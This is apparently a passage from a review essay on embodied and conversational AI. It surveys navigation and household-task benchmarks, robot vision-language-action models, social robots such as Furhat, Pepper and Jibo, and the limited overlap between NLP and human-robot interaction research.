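People shorten their descriptions partly because talking and typing take effort, whereas a model has no incentive to save words unless its training provides one. Vaduguru, Hua and colleagues (2025), in *Success and Cost Elicit Convention Formation for Efficient Communication*, trained a model to be both brief and understood. It wrote four descriptions of a picture, a second model guessed the picture from each, and the training favoured the shortest description that led to a correct guess. When the trained model played with people using photographs, its messages became 41% shorter over the course of a game, while its listeners' success rose by about 15%. Messages grew 7% longer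 when the training rewarded only success, and listeners made more mistakes when it rewarded only brevity.

Both methods taught models a conversational skill without using a body, which counts against the strong claim for that one skill. But using a shorter name is different from noticing that you haven't understood, and the evidence on teaching models when to ask is weaker. In the 2025 study, Shaikh and colleagues raised a small Llama model's score on RIFTS to 54% by telling it to ask a question whenever their prediction model flagged likely trouble. They had used the same kind of prediction to choose the test messages, so some of this gain was bound to happen.

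People often give a chatbot very little information, such as a piece of code with no request. This may be sensible, because a wrong answer arrives in seconds and takes one more message to correct. Letting the model guess can therefore be quicker than answering its questions, but it works less well when the user doesn't notice a wrong guess.

Zheng, Zheng and colleagues (2026) say in *Is That Clear?* that chatbots now ask clarifying questions more often, so the older counts may exaggerate the gap. To test how such questions affect users, they gave 180 people everyday decisions, such as choosing a flat, and had half of the people first answer two questions about their preferences. Some of the recommendations broke a requirement clearly stated in the instructions, such as a one-week deadline for fitting a lock.

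People who had answered questions felt better understood and were more satisfied than people who hadn't been asked anything. They also spent less time reading the recommendation (55 seconds on average, compared with 81) and accepted more of the faulty recommendations unchanged (52%, compared with 39%). Part of this difference may be harmless, because their recommendations matched their preferences, while the others got a random version. But they also pointed out fewer of the mistakes about things the assistant had asked them (23%, compared with 37% for other mistakes). In conversation, a question and its answer are normally good evidence that the person asking has understood. These users seem to have taken them that way, although the assistant had got the answer wrong.

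## How much of embodied language research in NLP is conversation?

In NLP research on "embodied" language, the agent usually has a simulated body but nobody to talk to, whereas the chatbots in those experiments talked with people but had no bodies.

Schlangen's footnote about this research cites two surveys. One, *A Survey of Embodied AI* (Duan, Yu and colleagues, 2021), reviews simulators and the three main tasks researchers set in them: exploring a building, finding the way to a goal, and answering questions about what is there. Neither exploring nor walking to a set of coordinates requires language. The survey leaves out robots in the physical world.

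*Vision-and-Language Navigation* (Gu, Stefani and colleagues, 2022) sorts 28 benchmarks (shared tests, usually with training data) for tasks that involve language by how much the agent can communicate. In 18, the agent gets all its instructions at the start. In another four, it can get guidance on the way, for example by sending a help signal and receiving the answer "go left". Only six, about a fifth, involve dialogue. These figures describe the field in early 2022, and a little-used benchmark counts as much as a popular one.

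### Finding the way and answering questions

In a paper also called *Vision-and-Language Navigation*, Anderson, Wu and colleagues (2017) introduced Room-to-Room, a navigation task set in scans of real buildings. The agent receives an image of its surroundings and written directions, such as to go upstairs, pass the table in the living room and turn left. It moves between fixed viewpoints until it decides to stop. The data include 21,567 sets of directions, averaging 29 words each.

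The simplest score is the share of attempts in which the agent stops close enough to the goal. Researchers usually also report a version that penalises detours:

SPL = (1/N) Σ Sᵢ · lᵢ / max(pᵢ, lᵢ)

Here N is the number of attempts, Sᵢ is 1 if attempt i succeeded and 0 if it failed, lᵢ is the length of the shortest route, and pᵢ is the length of the route the agent took. An agent that walks 20 metres to reach a goal when the shortest route is 10 metres scores 0.5. The formula has no term for the person who wrote the directions, and the agent has to guess if the directions are ambiguous.

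In embodied question answering, an agent starts somewhere in a simulated house and is asked a question, such as what colour an object is. It moves through the house, chooses when to stop, and then answers. Researchers score how close it got to the object and whether its answer was right. The original data set has 5,000 questions about 750 simulated environments. A program generated all the questions, so none came from a person who wanted to know the answer. In a later version, the agent may also have to handle objects, for instance by opening the fridge to check for an egg.

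Schlangen compares these tasks with "visual dialog", in which a program answers a series of questions about one picture. That task is limited too, but the program at least has to remember the earlier questions and answers. Navigation and embodied question answering don't require this, though the agent must keep track of a scene that changes as it moves.

### Household chores

In *ALFRED*, Shridhar, Han and colleagues (2019) gave an agent chores to do in 120 simulated rooms. The agent receives a goal, such as rinsing a mug and putting it in the coffee maker, usually with step-by-step instructions, and sees the room through a simulated camera. At each step it chooses one of 13 actions, such as moving ahead, picking something up, slicing or stopping. To act on an object, it must also mark the object's pixels in its view.

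The simulator then checks the state of the room. "Put a hot potato slice on the counter" has four conditions: there is a potato slice, a slice is hot, a slice is on the counter, and the hot slice is the one on the counter. An agent that puts a cold slice on the counter meets two of the four, so it scores 50% on a measure of partial success and zero on the main measure.

The agent needs so little of what Mara and Joe do because of how Shridhar and colleagues collected the instructions. A planning program with complete information about the room first carried out each chore. Workers then watched a video of it and wrote instructions for a "smart robot". The workers are no longer present when an agent reads those instructions.

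The agent receives the full written instructions before it moves, so it doesn't need to take turns or decide when to speak. The writer can't gesture at anything in the scene and must describe every object in words. The writer and the agent also don't have to agree on what the words mean, because the simulator already defines success. If the agent is unsure which object to slice, it can't ask.

Shridhar and colleagues also removed many misunderstandings in advance. They showed other workers three descriptions of the same chore and discarded any description that most workers picked out as different from the rest. These had mistakes such as "egg" for "potato", or "left" for "right". Filtering them out makes sense for a test, but in conversation people would have to notice and repair these mistakes themselves. The remaining instructions were clear enough that five people using a keyboard and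 mouse completed 91% of 100 chores without asking any questions.

### Tasks with a partner

Some tasks do have a second participant. *Executing Instructions in Situated Collaborative Interactions* (2019) introduced CerealBar, a game in which two players collect matching sets of cards. *Continual Learning for Grounded Instruction Generation by Observing Human Following Behavior* (2021) describes a leader who sees the whole board and writes instructions, and a follower who sees only part of it and carries them out. They take turns, so the leader can see how the follower interpreted one instruction before writing the next. This is a limited kind of conversational grounding, but the follower can't ask what the leader meant.

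The data for the Minecraft building task include 509 dialogues in which two people chat freely while one of them puts blocks together. MindCraft, also set in Minecraft, is about working out what each partner knows and believes during a joint task. Schlangen calls MindCraft and two similar tasks "a good start" because they give more weight to conversational grounding.

Padmakumar, Thomason and colleagues (2021) built the largest of these data sets, *TEACh*, from more than 3,000 sessions in which pairs of people did simulated chores. One person, the Commander, knows the chore, has a map and can look up where things are. The other, the Follower, controls the simulated body. They can communicate only by typing, but either can type at any time.

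The table compares these tasks using the four processes that, in Schlangen's scheme, connect an agent to the current moment. TEACh has two rows because researchers use it in two different ways.

| Task | Incremental processing | Conversational grounding | Incremental learning | Multimodal grounding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Room-to-Room | No | No | No | Words to places, no gestures |
| Embodied question answering | No | No | No | Words to objects, no gestures |
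| ALFRED | No | No | No | Words to objects, no gestures |
| CerealBar | Only between turns | By the leader only | Not tested | Words to cards and landmarks |
| Minecraft building and MindCraft | Possible in free chat | Yes, by typing | Possible, not tested | Words to blocks |
| TEACh, acting on a recorded chat | No | Only by the recorded people | Not tested | Words to objects, no gestures |
| TEACh, two programs | Possible in free chat | Possible, not scored | Possible, not tested | Words to objects, no gestures |

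The row on recorded chats shows how much conversation can be lost when people's interactions are turned into a task for a model. The people in TEACh talked a fair amount, exchanging about 14 messages per session to the Follower's 132 actions. The recordings include their mistakes and the corrections they gave each other. In the test, the researchers cut a session at a message, and the model has to predict what the Follower did next.

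**Incremental processing.** The messages reach the model as finished text. The model that Padmakumar and colleagues tested received all the messages joined together, separately from the earlier actions. If the Commander had typed "not that one" as the Follower picked up a cup, the model would have received both the message and the action, but not their order.

**Conversational grounding.** The model sends no messages. The human Follower has already asked any questions, and the model only has to use the answers, as an overhearer would.

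**Incremental learning.** The chat might contain a name the two people invented for something, but the researchers don't measure whether the model learns it.

Multimodal grounding here requires the model to connect "the cup" with a cup in its view. The model never has to interpret a gesture, because the Commander is present in the room only as a floating camera and cannot point.

The model barely used even the dialogue. It completed 4.8% of the tests in familiar rooms and 5.0% in unfamiliar ones, while a version that saw the room but received no dialogue completed 5.9% and 4.2%. Models have improved greatly since 2021, so these low scores don't show what is possible now. They do show that scores on a test full of dialogue can depend very little on that dialogue.

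When programs play both the Commander and the Follower, they have to exchange messages to pass on the details of the chore. Padmakumar and colleagues spent about 150 hours writing rules for such a pair. It completed 24% of the chores, including 55% of the coffee-making but none of the breakfasts. The messages were lists of actions with screen positions, so the Commander was in effect operating the Follower by remote control. *Retrospectives on the Embodied AI Workshop* (2022) attributes most of the failures to unusual situations that the planning rules didn't cover, not to misunderstandings.

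### From an instruction to a movement

In a simulator like ALFRED's, the agent chooses "pick up" and the object is in its hand, whereas a physical robot has to move its arm to the object. To control the arm, a vision-language-action model takes a camera image and an instruction and outputs numbers for how far to move and turn the gripper and whether to close it. The robot makes this small movement, the camera takes a new image, and the process repeats. Developers train these models on recordings of robots doing tasks, often controlled remotely by a person, so that the model learns which movement followed each image and instruction.

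*What Language Does and What the Evidence Supports* (Guo, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes several ways of producing the numbers. Google's RT-2 represents movements as tokens, so it predicts the next movement much as a language model predicts the next word. CogACT passes its combined representation of the image and instruction to a separate part, which starts with random numbers and gradually refines them into a movement. RT-H first predicts a short phrase that describes the movement, then predicts the movement itself.

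Suppose a robot like this is reaching for the nearer bracket and Mara says, "Not that one, this one." Because the model takes in a new image before each small movement, it could in principle change course if her words replaced the old instruction. But it outputs only movements, so it couldn't ask "This?" To hold a conversation, it would need a second kind of output or another model to generate speech.

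Many prominent robot models mainly take commands. Guo and colleagues classify Physical Intelligence's π0 and NVIDIA's GR00T N1 as using language mainly to state the task. Both companies have since released newer models, so this may not apply to their current robots.

When this research includes conversation, it is mostly to clarify or correct an instruction. KnowNo estimates whether the instruction and the scene make one choice clear enough, and if they don't, the robot asks a person. DROC stores people's corrections as rules for later tasks. Inner Monologue passes a person's feedback to the planner so that the robot can try again. Hi Robot comes closest to the shelf scene, because the user can interrupt with a comment about what is happening and the system turns it into a new command for the part that moves the robot. Clarification and correction are useful parts of conversation, as in Joe's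 "This?" and Mara's "Not that one", but they don't include nodding along or noticing that somebody has paused before answering.

### What does language contribute?

Guo and colleagues reviewed 105 papers on robots and simulated agents that use large pretrained models. They distinguish five roles for language, and most systems use it in more than one.

| Role | What language does | Example | Papers |
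|---|---|---|---|
| Specification | States what the agent should achieve | ViLaIn turns an instruction and a scene into a formal goal | 21 |
| Embodied representation | Describes the scene or the agent's state for later decisions | Octopi connects descriptions of objects with how they feel to the touch | 76 |
| Action orchestration | Selects and orders skills the agent already has | SayCan picks a skill that suits the request and is likely to work | 68 |
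| Grounding regulation | Uses new evidence to change what the agent does later | KnowNo asks when it is unsure | 52 |
| Execution coupling | Feeds directly into the production of movement | RT-2 produces movements as tokens | 62 |

"Grounding" in the fourth role means keeping words and behaviour consistent with the world. It can involve a person, but a sensor reading is also enough.

For each paper, the researchers then recorded what kinds of evidence it gives for the role it assigns to language.

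| Kind of evidence | What the paper has to show | Share of papers |
|---|---|---|
| Traceable route | How something expressed in language reaches the agent's behaviour | 100% |
| Targeted test | Changing or removing that language affects behaviour | 92.4% |
| Isolation | A matched comparison rules out the main alternative explanation | 81.0% |
| Check against the world | Something in the scene or simulator confirms or corrects the language | 72.4% |
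| Closed-loop feedback | The outcome of an action leads to a revision that changes a later attempt | 28.6% |

The first figure is 100% because the researchers included only papers with a traceable route. The other figures are fairly encouraging, except the last. But the researchers found only the traceable route for OpenVLA and GR00T N1, two well-known robot models.

Success at a task depends on the whole system, so it doesn't show what language contributed. In the CogACT experiments, changing the part that produces movements substantially altered the success rate, although the part that handles images and language stayed the same. Someone comparing only the final scores might have concluded that one version understood instructions better.

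In an even simpler example from the early ALFRED results, Shridhar and colleagues tested models on single steps of a chore, adjusting scores for path length. In familiar rooms, a model that received no language scored 87% on heating things, compared with 85% for the same kind of model with instructions. Microwaves look much alike, so an agent standing in front of one with a potato in its hand has little need for instructions. Language made a large difference in walking to the right place, where the scores were 49% with it and 28% without.

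The 28.6% is the share of papers with closed-loop feedback, in which a system changes what it does in response to an outcome, whether or not the new attempt succeeds. This doesn't require conversation, so a robot that drops a cup, sees this and changes its grip counts even if nobody has spoken. KnowNo asks people questions but isn't among the 30 papers in this group, presumably because it asks before it acts and not in response to an outcome.

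The review can't show how common dialogue is in the field, because Guo and colleagues chose papers in which language affects what an agent does. Their seven search phrases for the robotics side included "robot manipulation" and "robot navigation", but nothing about dialogue or human-robot interaction. They screened only the most-cited tenth of 1,478 search results, which favours older work, and added 70 papers found by reading and following citations. One author did the initial coding, and the team discussed the difficult cases. They say their figures aren't estimates for the whole field.

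### Are simple tasks a good first step?

*Room-Across-Room* (2020) extends Room-to-Room to instructions in English, Hindi and Telugu. It defends navigation as a task that researchers can tackle "but not solve" with current methods. Success is clearly defined, and progress should help with understanding language about the real world. Navigation also matters for conversation, because an agent that can't find a room won't be much use in discussing what is in it.

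Dialogue is also expensive to collect. Padmakumar and colleagues spent $105,000 on 4,365 sessions, or about $24 each, and roughly a quarter of the sessions failed. Each session needed two people at once. A model that asks questions also needs somebody to answer them during training and testing. Gu and colleagues note that researchers often have to build a program to do this, and the DialFRED benchmark uses a language model. Today's language models could answer far more questions than those of 2022, so this obstacle is smaller now, but judging by the models that played reference games in pairs, they would probably be unusual partners.

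Schlangen accepts that working on one part of a problem is a valid strategy, provided researchers keep the whole in mind. The objection is that the available methods shaped the tasks. Around 2017, researchers had good methods for turning one sequence into another, such as an English sentence into a French one. Navigation also turns one sequence into another, since it takes in words and images and produces actions. Anderson and colleagues describe navigation in almost these terms and add that many of the same methods apply.

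A good fit between task and methods doesn't prove that researchers chose the task to suit the methods. Anderson and colleagues also wanted robots that could follow spoken instructions, which is a sensible goal whatever the method. But *Room-Across-Room* partly supports Schlangen's point, since it recommends navigation for being within reach of current methods. Choosing tasks this way is reasonable for a while, but researchers may keep improving at the part they can already do without finding out whether the rest can be built on it.

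Researchers studied dialogue before navigation was solved. In Talk the Walk, a 2018 task, a guide with a map has to direct a tourist whose location the guide doesn't know, so the two must work out that location by talking. Four years later, Gu and colleagues still listed collaboration between people and agents as a future direction, because the humans in most navigation tasks only watch and advise.

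The older tasks are still in use. *AgentSpec* (2026) tests agents on seven chores from ALFRED, such as heating an apple and putting it in the fridge, and gives them a list of the objects within 1.5 metres. *Functional Cache Grafting* (2026) uses TEACh, which contains thousands of human conversations, to test a method for writing the code that controls an agent.

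## What has social robotics built, and why does NLP share so little with it?

Most of the simulated agents in NLP have no conversation partner. Researchers in social robotics, by contrast, put a machine in front of a person, let the two talk, and study how the person reacts. They have done this since the 1990s, with on-screen characters as well as robots, and their machines come much closer than NLP's agents to sitting in the room with Mara and Joe.

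### From Rea to Jibo

In the late 1990s, Justine Cassell and colleagues at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) built Rea, a life-size estate agent on a projection screen that showed visitors round virtual houses. Cameras followed the visitor's head and hands, and a microphone picked up their words. Rea could gesture while describing a room, nod, look away at the start of a turn, and stop talking when the visitor wanted to speak. Its designers wrote the rules for this behaviour by hand, and it could talk about little besides houses.

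A character on a flat screen can't easily look at one particular person. If it looks straight ahead, everybody in the room feels looked at, as with a portrait. Furhat, which researchers at KTH Royal Institute of Technology in Stockholm built just over a decade later, avoids this with a three-dimensional head. A projector displays an animated face on a translucent mask, and a mechanical neck turns the head, so Furhat can look at one person and then at another. It can also move its lips, smile and nod, but it has no arms, so it can't hand anyone an object.

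Pepper is a humanoid robot about as tall as a young child, with arms and a chest-mounted tablet. In *Situations of Group-Robot Interaction*, Jarske, Raudaskoski and colleagues (2025) filmed eight students trying to talk to one in 2022. In a quiz about local landmarks, Pepper asked the questions aloud and the students tapped their answers on the tablet. After a reset, Pepper was in idle mode, in which it reacts to people but follows no script. It returned a greeting and gave its name. When a student asked where it was from, it didn't respond, and after 4.6 seconds another student joked that it didn't know.

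Jibo, a small tabletop robot for the home, went on sale in 2017. It has a camera and a round screen for a face, and it can turn towards whoever is speaking. It has no hands to point with, so it can show what it is attending to only by turning towards it.

The later machines aren't better at everything. What a robot can do in conversation depends on its software at least as much as on its body. Rea stopped talking when interrupted in the 1990s, but Furhat's standard software doesn't allow interruptions, as Skantze and Irfan explain in *Applying General Turn-taking Models to Conversational Human-Robot Interaction* (2025). People make noises while they listen, and a robot that stopped for every cough and "mm-hm" would keep breaking off for no reason, so ignoring the listener can be the better option.

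### What does a robot in the room do for people?

Robots cost more than characters on screens, and most social robots don't need to pick anything up. Deng, Mutlu and Matarić (2019) therefore asked in *Embodiment in Socially Interactive Robots* when a physical body is worth having. They reviewed 65 experiments from 2003 to 2017 that compared a physical robot with a less physical alternative, such as the same robot drawn on a screen. In 63.1% of the experiments, the results entirely favoured the physical robot. Another 15.4% were mixed but leaned towards it, 15.4% found no difference, and about 6% were partly or wholly against it.

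The next table separates what people thought of the agent from how well they did the task, and gives the number of experiments with each result.

| What the researchers measured | Better with a physical robot | No difference | Worse |
|---|---|---|---|
| What people thought of the agent | 43 | 7 | 7 |
| How well people did the task | 37 | 12 | 3 |

Deng and colleagues say that 57 experiments measured performance, but the counts in the second row add up to 52. They seem to have used the smaller total, because their figure of 71% in favour of the robot is 37 out of 52.

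In an experiment by Bainbridge and colleagues, an agent asked people to move stacks of books and then to throw some of them in the bin. More people did so when a robot in the room asked than when a virtual one did. In another experiment, by Segura and colleagues, people chose a robot more often than its on-screen double and found it less annoying, though their other ratings didn't reflect this. Segura and colleagues concluded that a body is useful for a home companion but hardly necessary for an information kiosk, and that an agent without one may work just as well when people have to reveal something personal.

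The results strongly favour physical robots, but a count like this probably overstates their advantage. It gives an experiment with 20 people the same weight as one with 100, and 24 of the 65 experiments had fewer than 30 participants. Researchers are also more likely to publish a difference than the lack of one. Most of the encounters were short, so some of the effect may come from the novelty of meeting a robot. Unlike a character on a screen, a robot on the table is both solid and in the same place as the person, and the count doesn't separate the effects of these two differences.

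A more recent comparison outside the laboratory found a smaller difference. For *Are We Generalizing from the Exception?*, Müller, Jeschke and Richert (2025) placed talking guides near the entrance of a German museum. Visitors talked with the robot Furhat in the summer of 2024 and with an on-screen character in the autumn, and both used much the same software. The 113 people who rated Furhat gave the conversation 3.46 out of 5 on average, and the 75 who rated the character gave it 3.27. Different people visited in different months, so even this small difference may have nothing to do with the body.

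People also interpret a robot's movements, whether or not they mean anything. The students with Pepper waved at the height of its face and leaned into its line of sight. When one of them greeted it in Finnish, its head turned towards the door, and the group took this to mean that it didn't know the language. Pepper was in English mode, but its head may have turned for another reason. Joe's squint at the bracket showed Mara what Joe was thinking, whereas the students supplied most of the meaning of Pepper's behaviour themselves. Jarske and colleagues describe how the students worked together to make sense of whatever Pepper did or failed to do.

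These experiments compare how people respond to a robot and to a character on a screen. A person may find the robot more engaging, follow its gaze more easily and do more of what it asks, even if the same program runs both. Because the experiments don't test what a machine learns from having a body, they couldn't support the strong claim even if every one of them had favoured the robot.

### How far apart are the two fields?

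In January 2020, 38 researchers met for a week at Schloss Dagstuhl, a computer science conference centre in Germany, to discuss how people talk with robots and virtual agents. The organisers' report, *Spoken Language Interaction with Virtual Agents and Robots (SLIVAR)*, by Devillers, Kawahara and colleagues, says that research on spoken language and research on human-robot interaction (HRI) have "only modest overlap". Speech researchers often work with whatever robot is available, or with no robot at all. Roboticists typically use off-the-shelf speech software without asking whether it suits the robot. As a result, a machine that looks nothing like a person may have a human voice, which leads people to expect abilities it doesn't have.

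The report's summary does not quantify the overlap, so "modest" is the judgement of people who know both fields. They were comparing HRI with speech research, which already deals with sound, timing and interruptions. Most NLP works with text, so it probably overlaps even less with social robotics.

Researchers in the United States had held a similar workshop three months earlier. Marge, Espy-Wilson and Ward (2020) list its 31 recommendations in *Spoken Language Interaction with Robots*. The researchers recommended that every part of a robot's software work incrementally and in real time, and that robots combine speech with gaze, gesture and movement, keep several interpretations open when none is certain, and cope with more than one person. They also asked for a basic talking robot that a newcomer could buy ready to use.

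One of their examples shows why a robot can't treat speech as text with sound added. Somebody says "put that there" while pointing first at an object and then at a place. The robot has to match each word with the right gesture, although its camera and speech recogniser report with different delays. People also vary in whether they point as they say "there" or just afterwards.

But Marge and colleagues accept that ordinary conversational software is enough for a robot that stays on a desk and chats. Furhat and Jibo often do little more than this, so some social robots are closer to a chatbot with a face than to a partner that could help with a shelf.

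Six of the 29 contributors to the American report were also at the Dagstuhl meeting, according to the participant list in Schloss Dagstuhl's *Spoken Language Interaction with Virtual Agents and Robots (SLIVAR)*. Schlangen and Skantze also attended the Dagstuhl meeting. Yoav Artzi, who worked on CerealBar and on how models shorten descriptions, contributed to the American report. The fields therefore have some people in common, but these two lists can't show how many.

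### Why do they share so little?

Robots differ from one another far more than computers do. *The State of SLIVAR* (Kennington, 2021), a summary of both meetings, points out that some have wheels and others feet, some have arms and others lifts, and most are designed for one narrow job. Software written for one may not run on another. Speech recognition that works well on a telephone can also fail on a robot, because the motors make noise, the acoustics change as the robot moves, and the robot has to listen while it is talking. Somebody who wants to study conversation with robots has to learn about both robots and dialogue systems before getting any results, whereas studying text requires only a computer.

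The two fields also count different things as evidence. NLP researchers compare programs on shared tests. Anyone with a new language model can run it on RIFTS, the test of when to ask a question, without recruiting users. HRI researchers usually recruit people, have them interact with a particular robot, and measure what they do or ask what they thought. Skantze and Irfan needed an hour and a half from each of their 39 participants to compare two versions of one robot. Testing a third version would require recruiting people again, because a recording of one conversation doesn't show what the person would have said to a different robot.

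A shared test leaves out the user, as ALFRED did when its instructions became fixed text. A user study avoids this problem, but its results may depend on the robot, the task and the participants. Deng and colleagues found that performance measures varied greatly between experiments and that the field still lacked well-established measures for many of its new uses. An NLP researcher looking for a score to improve would therefore have trouble finding one in this literature.

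The data are also hard to share because they show people's faces. In *ERR@HRI 2.0 Challenge*, Cao, Parreira and colleagues (2025) asked other teams to build programs that detect when a robot has made a mistake. To protect the participants, they released 581 measurements, such as head position and loudness, but not the recordings. The precaution is sensible, but nobody can train an ordinary video model on these measurements.

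Researchers in the two fields also publish in different places. The events that followed the Dagstuhl seminar were spread over conferences on dialogue, human-robot interaction (HRI), artificial intelligence and speech, and a specialist in one of these might never attend the others. Even researchers who do meet may have different goals. Kennington describes HRI as concerned with how people perceive robots and behave towards them, including the age, gender and status they assign to a robot from its looks. An NLP researcher trying to make a program understand a sentence could reasonably regard these as side issues, although they affect what people will say to the robot.

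Recent progress in NLP has also helped robots less than one might expect. Kennington, Lison and Schlangen (2025), in *Prior Lessons of Incremental Dialogue and Robot Action Management*, argue that current language models aren't fully incremental, because they can't revise an interpretation or an output when new input arrives. A model generates tokens in order and never changes earlier ones. Suppose Mara says "Put it in the upper hole" and then "no, the lower one". The model can use the correction in its next output, but other software has to cancel the sentence the robot has begun or stop its moving arm.

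According to *Prior Lessons of Incremental Dialogue and Robot Action Management*, there is very little research on incremental dialogue management, or how a system should decide what to do while the other person is still talking. The paper was submitted in October 2023 and published in December 2025, so the models it calls "current" may include older ones. Full-duplex models have made listening while speaking more common since then. But a robot that hears a correction in time must still decide which of its plans to drop.

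### Letting a language model do the talking

Several teams have recently connected general-purpose language models to social robots. Skantze and Irfan did this to study timing. Each participant talked with the robot Furhat for seven minutes under its standard system and seven under a new one, and GPT-3.5 generated the robot's words in both. They discussed ethical dilemmas, such as whether to lie to spare somebody's feelings, because people often pause to think partway through answering such questions.

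The standard system waited for about a second of silence before it started to prepare a reply, and a red light showed people when it wasn't listening. The new system used two turn-taking models to predict, from the words and the sound, when the person was about to finish, and it began preparing replies while they were still talking. If they went on and said something different, it discarded the reply and started another, which partly compensates for a language model's inability to revise.

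The median delay fell from 2.7 seconds to 1.5. Participants listened to their own conversations afterwards and marked where the robot hadn't let them speak. By this measure, the share of the robot's turns that interrupted them fell from 16.6% to 6.9%. Reducing both delay and interruptions is a good result, because a system that relies on silence can normally reduce one only by increasing the other. Of the 39 participants, 27 preferred the new system, nine preferred the old one and three had no preference. Some liked the red light because it helped them pace the conversation.

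The experiment can't show how much of the improvement in people's ratings came from the turn-taking models. The new system also let people interrupt and had no red light, and the researchers told participants they could talk to it as they would to a human. But instructions alone seem unlikely to have made the robot both faster and less likely to interrupt. People didn't rate the old system as significantly slower, perhaps because the robot asked most of the questions and it seemed natural for it to need time to think of the next one.

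A median of 1.5 seconds is about seven times the usual gap between turns when two people talk. Generating the words and the voice alone took around 1.5 seconds, so even a robot with perfect timing would often have had no reply ready. Faster models would help. The participants also wore headsets, so the robot did not have to pick out their voices in a room.

### Jibo decides where to look

In *A Modern System Recipe for Situated Embodied Human–Robot Conversation*, Lee, Gillet and colleagues (2026) connected Jibo to OpenAI's Realtime and Google's Gemini Live, newer models that take in live sound and produce speech directly. The model could issue five commands: look at the person, look at an object, scan the room and save the views, search those views for something, or request the current camera image. It decided when to use each one during the conversation.

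The researchers tried this in six situations at home. Jibo had to coach somebody on their posture, help with a trigonometry problem on a whiteboard, suggest a place for a lamp, examine a sick plant, compare outfits, and find misplaced items. The researchers tested four versions of the system. Two had all the commands, one with each company's model. The other two used OpenAI's model, one without the commands for objects and one without the command for looking at people. Each version was filmed once in each situation, for a total of 24 videos of about two minutes each.

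Two annotators then watched the videos and marked what Jibo should have done at each turn. The table compares their judgements with what the two complete versions did. The first pair of columns shows recall, which is how often the model used a command when the annotators thought it should. The second pair shows precision, which is how often the annotators agreed with the model's use of a command.

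| Command | Recall, OpenAI | Recall, Gemini | Precision, OpenAI | Precision, Gemini |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Look at the person | 100% | 100% | 52% | 68% |
| Search for something in the room | 70% | 60% | 100% | 100% |
| Request the camera image | 60% | 62% | 100% | 100% |
| Look at an object | 19% | 17% | 100% | 67% |

Jibo looked at the person whenever the model chose nothing else, so the perfect recall for that behavior is less impressive than it seems. The last row shows that Jibo fixed its gaze on an object less than a fifth of the times the annotators thought it should. Lee and colleagues point out that failing to look is itself a mistake, because the person can no longer tell whether they and the robot are attending to the same thing. In the shelf scene, Mara would be pointing at a bracket while Jibo kept looking at her face.

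The robot's words were much better. Annotators rated the relevance of its replies and whether they stayed on topic at about 4.65 out of 5, averaged over the four versions. Removing the commands for objects lowered this rating only from 4.79 to 4.50, but lowered the rating for understanding and attending to objects from 4.83 to 3.47. A robot can apparently hold a sensible conversation about a plant while doing a poor job of showing that it knows which plant is being discussed.

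These results are hard to reconcile, because the same annotators who found that the complete OpenAI version looked at objects only 19% of the time rated it 4.83 for dealing with them. This is probably partly because the command for searching also turns Jibo's head towards what it finds. If the model searched for an object when the annotators wanted it to look at one, that would be counted as an error, but Jibo would still look attentive in the video. The annotators also often disagreed about which of the two commands was right, and their overall agreement was only 0.41 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. The 17% and 19% may therefore be too low as measures of how well the model behaved.

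These results also don't show that the model needed to learn in a body. When Lee and colleagues removed the command for looking at people, recall for looking at objects rose from 19% to 40% without further training. They suspect that the descriptions of the commands were too similar, which rewriting them could fix.

The study is also very small. Each version attempted each situation only once, so a single bad run could shift the averages a good deal. The annotators knew in general how the system worked, though not which version they were watching. They were also judging somebody else's conversation on video, and a person talking to the robot may be much less patient than a person watching it.

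The average delay was about 690 ms with OpenAI's model and 740 ms with Google's, and both varied widely. Both were twice as fast as Skantze and Irfan's robot, although the situations and equipment were different. Between people, a silence of around 700 ms tends to come before an unwelcome answer. The annotators still rated the timing of the complete OpenAI version 4.83 out of 5, so observers may not hold a robot to the standard they would apply to Joe.

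Even if it ran faster, the model would still choose its actions turn by turn. It can look at the right bracket only after somebody has finished asking about it, while a human partner would glance at it halfway through the sentence, and the speaker would notice. Lee and colleagues list these smaller movements as future work.

### Mistakes and groups

The recordings behind the ERR@HRI challenge show roughly how often such systems make errors. They cover nearly 16 hours of conversation between 42 people and machines that use language models, but less than four of those hours involve a robot, and the rest involve a voice assistant in a smart speaker. Two annotators counted an error whenever the machine interrupted, didn't respond, gave an error message or said something inappropriate.

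They found 158 errors with the robot, or one every 85 seconds, and 256 with the voice assistant, or one every 170 seconds. The robot recordings come from a study of how robots should handle interruptions, and most of the tasks were different too, so the comparison doesn't show that having a body doubles the error rate.

People in relaxed conversation need repairs about as often as this robot made errors, going by the rate that Dingemanse and colleagues found. The two rates measure different things, but they suggest that some trouble is normal. People usually notice it at once and deal with it in a few words, whereas a robot that has misunderstood may just continue. Cao and colleagues built a simple program to detect the robot's errors from the user's face, head movements and speech. It caught about 40% of them in 20 test sessions, with 163 false alarms. Only two of the nine teams that registered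 for the challenge submitted programs, and both did better than this one.

Conversation with a group is harder for a robot than conversation with one person. In *Fast Multi-Party Open-Ended Conversation with a Social Robot*, Abbo, Pinto-Bernal and colleagues (2025) had 30 young adults talk with Furhat in pairs, again with GPT-3.5 generating the robot's replies. Voice recognition identified the speaker correctly for only 18.4% of what people said in the shared conversation, and for 77% it produced no identification. Much of the trouble came from short remarks and overlapping speech, which are common in ordinary conversation. Face recognition worked for 80%, which partly made up for this.

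Sixty per cent of the participants said Furhat had interrupted them or talked over someone. Its replies took 1.35 seconds on average and sometimes nearly five, not counting the time needed to recognise speech and produce the voice. Yet 97% said it had followed the conversation, and 77% said it had contributed naturally. As with Jibo, the language model handled the content fairly well, and most of the problems were about who was speaking and when.

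Abbo and colleagues also had each pair hold two separate conversations with the robot at once, as might happen at a reception desk. One person mentioned a coming trip to Peru. When the other asked about travel destinations, Furhat said that Peru came to mind. The researchers give this as an example of involving both people. It may have been charming in the laboratory, but repeating one visitor's plans to another would be a serious fault at a hospital reception desk.

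Changing only the wording doesn't seem to help much with groups. German has different words for "you" for one person and for several, and Müller and colleagues had their museum guides, a robot and an on-screen character, use the plural when a camera detected a group. The change didn't make visitors more satisfied with either guide. A robot that uses the plural while looking at one person may still leave the others out.

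### Is the overlap growing?

There are signs that work on social robots is reaching NLP, or at least its dialogue researchers. Kennington reported in 2021 that a special interest group for speech with robots and virtual agents was forming. SIGDIAL's *Embodied Conversational Systems in Human–Robot Interaction*, an announcement from the main association for research on dialogue, lists papers from a 2025 special issue on such robots in the journal *Dialogue & Discourse*. Kennington and colleagues presented their paper from that issue at SIGDIAL's 2026 conference.

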